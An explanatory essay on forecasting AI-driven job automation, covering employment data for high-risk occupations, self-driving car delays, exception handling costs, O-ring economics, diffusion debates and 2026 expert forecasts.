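Frey and Osborne's 2013 study became famous for its estimate that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. Machine-learning researchers labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not, and Frey and Osborne used a statistical model to extend these judgements to 702. An occupation counted as high-risk if its estimated probability of automation was over 70%. The study estimated what machines could technically do, though many readers took it as a forecast of job losses.

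In *Rethinking Automation Risk*, Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) compared these probabilities with changes in American employment between 2019 and 2024. They could match 70 occupations, chosen because an earlier study had rated them as especially suited or unsuited to help from AI. Employment fell by an average of 3% in the high-risk occupations and 6% in the moderate-risk ones. In slides on the same project, Broady reports an average rise of 1.9% in the low-risk ones.

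These averages give a tiny occupation as much weight as a huge one. The number of people working as models rose by 131%, and without them the high-risk average would be about −6%. Some predictions look good, since the number of telemarketers fell by 51% and switchboard operators by 47%. But 28% more people were driving industrial trucks and tractors, a job with an estimated risk of 93%.

Broader studies also found that high-risk jobs did worse than others but did not collapse. The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation* reports that over about a decade from 2012, employment grew by 6% in high-risk jobs and 18% in low-risk ones. According to *AI Hasn't Been So Bad for Jobs*, a US Bureau of Labor Statistics researcher found that 11 occupations considered threatened by AI grew by an average of 13.9% between 2008 and 2018. The number of interpreters and translators rose by 49.4%,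 even though machine translation improved greatly over that period.

Demand is the simplest explanation for the translators. Cheap machine translation may lead companies to translate far more text, some of which still needs a person. Exceptions could be part of the reason a person is still needed, but so could legal liability or a customer's taste. None of these studies recorded what the remaining workers spent their time on, so we can't tell from them how many jobs survived because of exceptions. The studies also ended before companies had agents that could do much of an office job, and the second of Frey and Osborne's two decades runs until 2033.

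### Self-driving cars

Ford said in 2016 that it would have fully driverless cars in commercial service by 2021. In 2019 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the company would have over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Neither forecast came true. Brooks (2022) recalls in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* that in 2018 the press and the public thought truck-driving jobs were about to disappear.

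Brooks published a list of dated predictions that January and has scored it every year since. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026), he concludes that the list was slightly too optimistic overall, though many readers considered it very pessimistic.

The delay to driverless cars is the best historical evidence for the claim about exceptions. People clearly wanted the product, and driving on an ordinary street was not the hardest part. One rare event did lasting damage to General Motors' Cruise, which for a time ran the leading service in the United States. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian, and a Cruise car then dragged the victim tens of feet. GM suspended the service in late 2023 and closed it in December 2024. The accident wasn't the only reason. Brooks writes that Cruise had not been entirely open about its safety problems, and GM said expanding the business would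 take too much time and money.

Brooks points out that "self-driving car" originally meant a car that a family could own and send anywhere, but now means a taxi service in particular cities with staff in the background. Waymo succeeded partly by choosing where its cars would drive and keeping people available to help them. Forecasts of driverless taxis have therefore come true in some cities, several years late, but forecasts of cars that need no outside help have not.

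Some of that help is very simple. Waymo pays gig workers about $20 for tasks like closing a door that a passenger has left open. This is a familiar exception, and the car can detect it but cannot close the door itself. A taxi driver would do it at no extra charge. If one ride in 100 ended this way, the average ride would cost 20 cents more, which is annoying but no obstacle to the business. Brooks expects the rate of human intervention to determine whether these services make money.

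### Forecasts that were too slow

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting competitions, about the future of AI and other risks. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this outcome a probability of 2.3%, and the experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

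The forecasts that were too fast were about machines spreading through factories, jobs and streets, while the olympiad forecasts were about what a model could do on problems with checkable answers. A model can write a proof without anyone changing a plant layout or finding customers. The olympiad is only one example, and people remember it because it was surprising, but it suggests that forecasts can be too slow about what models can do and too fast about how widely they will be used. An impressive new model is therefore weak evidence that companies will soon run it unsupervised. If they roll it out slowly, that is also weak evidence that it can't do the work.

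### How much of the work is exceptions

A small share of cases can take up a large share of the working time. Let *e* be the exception rate and suppose an exception takes *k* times as long as a routine case. The share of working time that goes on exceptions is then

*ek* / (*ek* + 1 − *e*).

In the accounts department, 5% of invoices are exceptions. If each takes 15 minutes, ten times as long as a routine invoice, exceptions take up 34% of the processing time. The table applies these figures to a department that handles 10,000 invoices a month.

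| What the agent does | Hours of human work left | Share saved | Invoices handled per hour of human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 363 | – | 28 |
| Every routine invoice | 125 | 66% | 80 |
| Every routine invoice and four-fifths of exceptions | 25 | 93% | 400 |
| The same, but a person glances at every invoice for a minute | 192 | 47% | 52 |

An agent that can't handle any exceptions still saves two-thirds of the labour, provided it recognises them and passes them to people. Automation can therefore have large effects on employment long before full autonomy. But raising the labour saved from 66% to 93% has a larger effect than it seems, because each hour of human work then supports five times as many invoices. Forecasters who consider only routine cases will underestimate how suddenly the need for people could fall once agents become good at exceptions.

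The 20 invoices with unforeseen exceptions take only five hours of this time, or 1.4% of the total. If each took five hours, as a contract dispute might, they would make up 22% of the larger total. But judging by the last row of the table, the labour spent looking for silent failures may slow the spread of automation more than the exceptions do.

### O-rings and weak links

In the accounts department, the hours for each kind of invoice simply add up. In many jobs, one badly done task also spoils the value of the others. The economist Michael Kremer built a model of such work in 1993 and named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. If a product takes *n* tasks and *q* is the quality of each, its value is proportional to

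*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ.

Perfect work on nine tasks is worth nothing if the tenth has a quality of zero.

In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) use this idea to study which tasks a company automates. They find that the value of automating one task depends on how the others are done, so a company may have to automate several at once or none. In a made-up example, a report is worth $100 if both its data and its analysis are perfect. People do each task at 50% quality, so the report is worth $25. Automating a task costs $25 and raises its quality to 90%. Automating one task raises the report's value to $45, a gain of $20, which doesn't cover the cost. Automating both raises the value to $81, a gain of $56 at a cost of $50.

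Automation could appear to stall and then spread quickly. An AI agent may improve slightly every month without any company buying it, until it becomes worth buying for the whole job. A forecaster who extends the early trend would underestimate how fast automation later spreads.

Gans and Goldfarb also assume that a worker has a fixed amount of time. When machines take some of the tasks, the worker can spend longer on the rest and do them better. An accountant who no longer matches routine invoices can spend the whole day on disputes. Because the qualities of the tasks multiply, good machine work on the routine tasks also makes the accountant's attention to disputes more valuable, so the accountant's pay can rise. Many forecasts of jobs at risk use measures of "exposure" that add up the risk to each task. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that such measures overstate how many workers machines will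 displace when tasks depend on each other.

The result applies to partial automation. If exceptions are the accountant's last task and an agent learns to handle them too, the accountant no longer benefits from a bottleneck. Exceptions can therefore protect a job, and even raise its pay, but only until agents can handle them. The model is theoretical and does not predict when that will happen.

Charles Jones, another economist, applies related reasoning to whole economies, in which the least productive tasks are weak links that hold back total output. Suppose that machines make a set of tasks free, and that those tasks used to account for a share *s* of all costs. In a standard model of this kind, output from the same resources grows by a factor of

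(1 − *s*)^(−1/(1 − *σ*)).

Here *σ* measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. It is 0 if the economy needs all tasks in fixed proportions, and the formula applies only when it is below 1. If a fifth of all work becomes free, output rises by 25% when *σ* is 0 and by 56% when *σ* is 0.5. If 99% becomes free, output grows a hundredfold even when *σ* is 0.

People who expect slow change and people who expect explosive change can both use this formula. Most of the gain comes from automating the last few per cent of work, so it matters a great deal whether some exceptions will always remain unautomated. But the remaining work could instead be routine physical work, such as fitting a wiring harness, which would hold output back in the same way.

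### When automating a task pays

A machine that can do a task may still cost more than it saves. Maja Svanberg and colleagues studied this in 2024 for computer vision, which extracts information from images. They found that at the prices of the time, only 23% of the work such systems could do, measured by wages, was worth automating for American companies.

In one example, a small bakery has five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year and spend 6% of their time checking ingredients by eye. A perfect vision system would save $14,400 a year, which is less than it would cost to build and run. The bakery is too small to justify automating the task, even if nothing unusual ever happens there.

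Telephone companies faced the same problem a century earlier. Replacing operators with automatic switching was at first profitable only in larger markets. It spread as the equipment improved and the areas it served grew.

Fixed costs are especially hard to recover when automating exceptions, because each kind is rare. Suppose a handler for one kind of invoice problem costs $5,000 to build and test, and the problem occurs five times a month. If an employee paid $40 an hour would spend 15 minutes on each case, the handler saves $50 a month and takes more than eight years to pay for itself. An accounts department may therefore leave hundreds of fully understood exceptions to people. If 500 companies split the cost of the handler, each pays $10 and recovers it within a week.

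### Slow or fast diffusion

A general agent might not need an exception handler, and disagreement about this is a large part of why some people expect automation to spread slowly and others expect it to spread fast.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the best-known case for slow diffusion in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They expect AI to become about as important as electricity or the internet, but over decades. In their view, AI methods can improve quickly, but their use spreads only as fast as people, companies and institutions adapt, especially where mistakes are dangerous. In an often-cited precedent, factories gained little from replacing one large steam engine with one large electric motor, and much more after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor. Ayres credits that change with much of the rise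 in American productivity growth after the First World War, decades after the first electric motors.

The robot forecasts and the time Waymo needed both support this view. Exceptions fit easily into the argument, though it doesn't depend on them. A company that wants an agent to handle its exceptions may first have to write down which customers get priority and decide who pays for mistakes, and a better model won't do either for it.

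The case for fast diffusion rests on how agents differ from robots and clerks. A developer can improve one model and update every copy, whereas each clerk has to learn separately how to deal with a supplier that has split in two. A developer could also see more rare cases than any one company does. If a problem comes up once in ten years at each of 1,000 companies, a developer that could learn from all of them would see it about 100 times a year. And an agent that reasons well may handle a problem correctly the first time it sees it. Forecasters who underestimated AI at mathematics have reason to be careful about ruling this out.

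The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, expects capability to rise quickly. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the project's forecasts slightly earlier. One of its milestones is an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it. Users inside an AI company are experts and can test most results, so this milestone could arrive years before an ordinary accounts department trusts an agent with its bank account.

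The weakest part of the fast view is its assumption that companies share the same problems. Many of the 1,000 companies will not let a developer study their disputes with suppliers, and the right answer may differ from one company to the next. An update can also spread a mistake to every copy of the agent. The slow view relies heavily on evidence from technologies that needed new buildings or machines. A company can give an agent access to its existing email and ledger in an afternoon, which is perhaps why chatbots were at first adopted so much faster than robots.

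Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon's cloud-computing business, takes a position between the two in *It's time to be right* (2026). He is very optimistic about agents but thinks their defects will limit the market more than their abilities will. Everyone can safely use an agent whose defects are rare and minor, but if the defects are rare and serious, only experts can, because somebody has to find and fix what went wrong. Brooker gives no data for this hypothesis, and his employer sells tools for making agents more reliable. But the hypothesis does explain how a technology could be highly capable yet confined to a fairly small group of professional users.

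### Forecasts and adoption in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the most careful recent forecasts. In April and May 2026, the institute asked its panel about artificial general intelligence, which it defined as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. To qualify, the system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

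The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

Even this milestone would not imply full autonomy. A system could meet the definition while failing on a tenth of the tasks in every occupation, and those tasks might well include handling exceptions. As in the accounts department example, a tenth of the tasks could be much more than a tenth of the work. However, automation could start to matter years before 2050, because employers could save a great deal of labour without a system that outperforms top professionals in every occupation.

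The panel's short-term forecasts already look slow. It expected the longest software tasks that AI could complete with 80% success to reach 3 to 4 hours by the end of 2026, but METR reported 3.1 hours before the survey closed. The median expert expected 8 hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. At METR's doubling time of 129 days, going from 3.1 hours to 8 would take about six months, although METR's test has few tasks long enough to measure this well. Since their first survey in 2025, experts and superforecasters have both raised their estimates of AI's effect on society by 2040, and superforecasters have raised theirs more.

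Use of AI has grown very fast by some measures. Broady and colleagues cite estimates that a tenth of the world's population had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025, and OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. These counts are weak evidence of how much work people delegate to AI, because someone who asks for a recipe counts as much as a company that lets an agent pay its suppliers. Spotify's deep adoption is more informative. According to Broady and colleagues, the company has announced that most of its developers no longer need to write code but still review what AI has written.

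Employment figures don't yet show broad displacement. Total employment in the 38 occupations that seemed best suited to help from AI rose 4% from 2019 to 2024, despite a small fall in the final year. In 35 occupations that seemed least suited to it, employment fell about 1% over the same period. The pandemic affected both groups, and 2024 was too early for agents to have had much effect.

### What would tell the two views apart

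The most useful number would be how many cases per thousand still need a person, measured in the same process over several years. An accounts department that starts at 50 would fall below one in less than three years if the number halved every six months, but would take about 17 years if it halved every three years. The department could report steady progress after the first year in either case, so the rate of decline matters more than any single result.

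The timing of the decline would also help show its cause. If better models can handle exceptions without companies reorganising their work, the number should fall at many companies soon after a new model comes out. If reorganisation is needed, the number should fall at different times, even among companies that use the same model. The gradual lengthening of Claude Code's turns is weak evidence for the second pattern, although programmers' habits may be a poor guide to those of accounts departments.

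Escalations could also fall because an agent has stopped asking for help when it should. Companies would therefore need to audit a random sample of finished cases. They would also need to count the time people spend checking work as well as resolving exceptions, because an agent that halves its escalations but requires a person to look at every invoice saves very little time. The mix of cases has to stay the same too, because a company that trusts its agent will give it harder work, and the agent may then appear to be getting worse.

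It would also help to record when each new kind of exception first appears and how long it takes before agents at other companies can handle it. If a problem solved at one company disappears from the others within weeks, the argument about copies is right. If each company has to solve it again, agents are spreading more like factory robots did, one installation at a time.

Cost and demand need to be measured separately. If the price per case falls sharply and companies still don't use agents for work that the agents do reliably, neither price nor exceptions can be the main obstacle. If companies avoid agents only where audits find silent failures, exceptions are a much better explanation. Few companies publish such figures.
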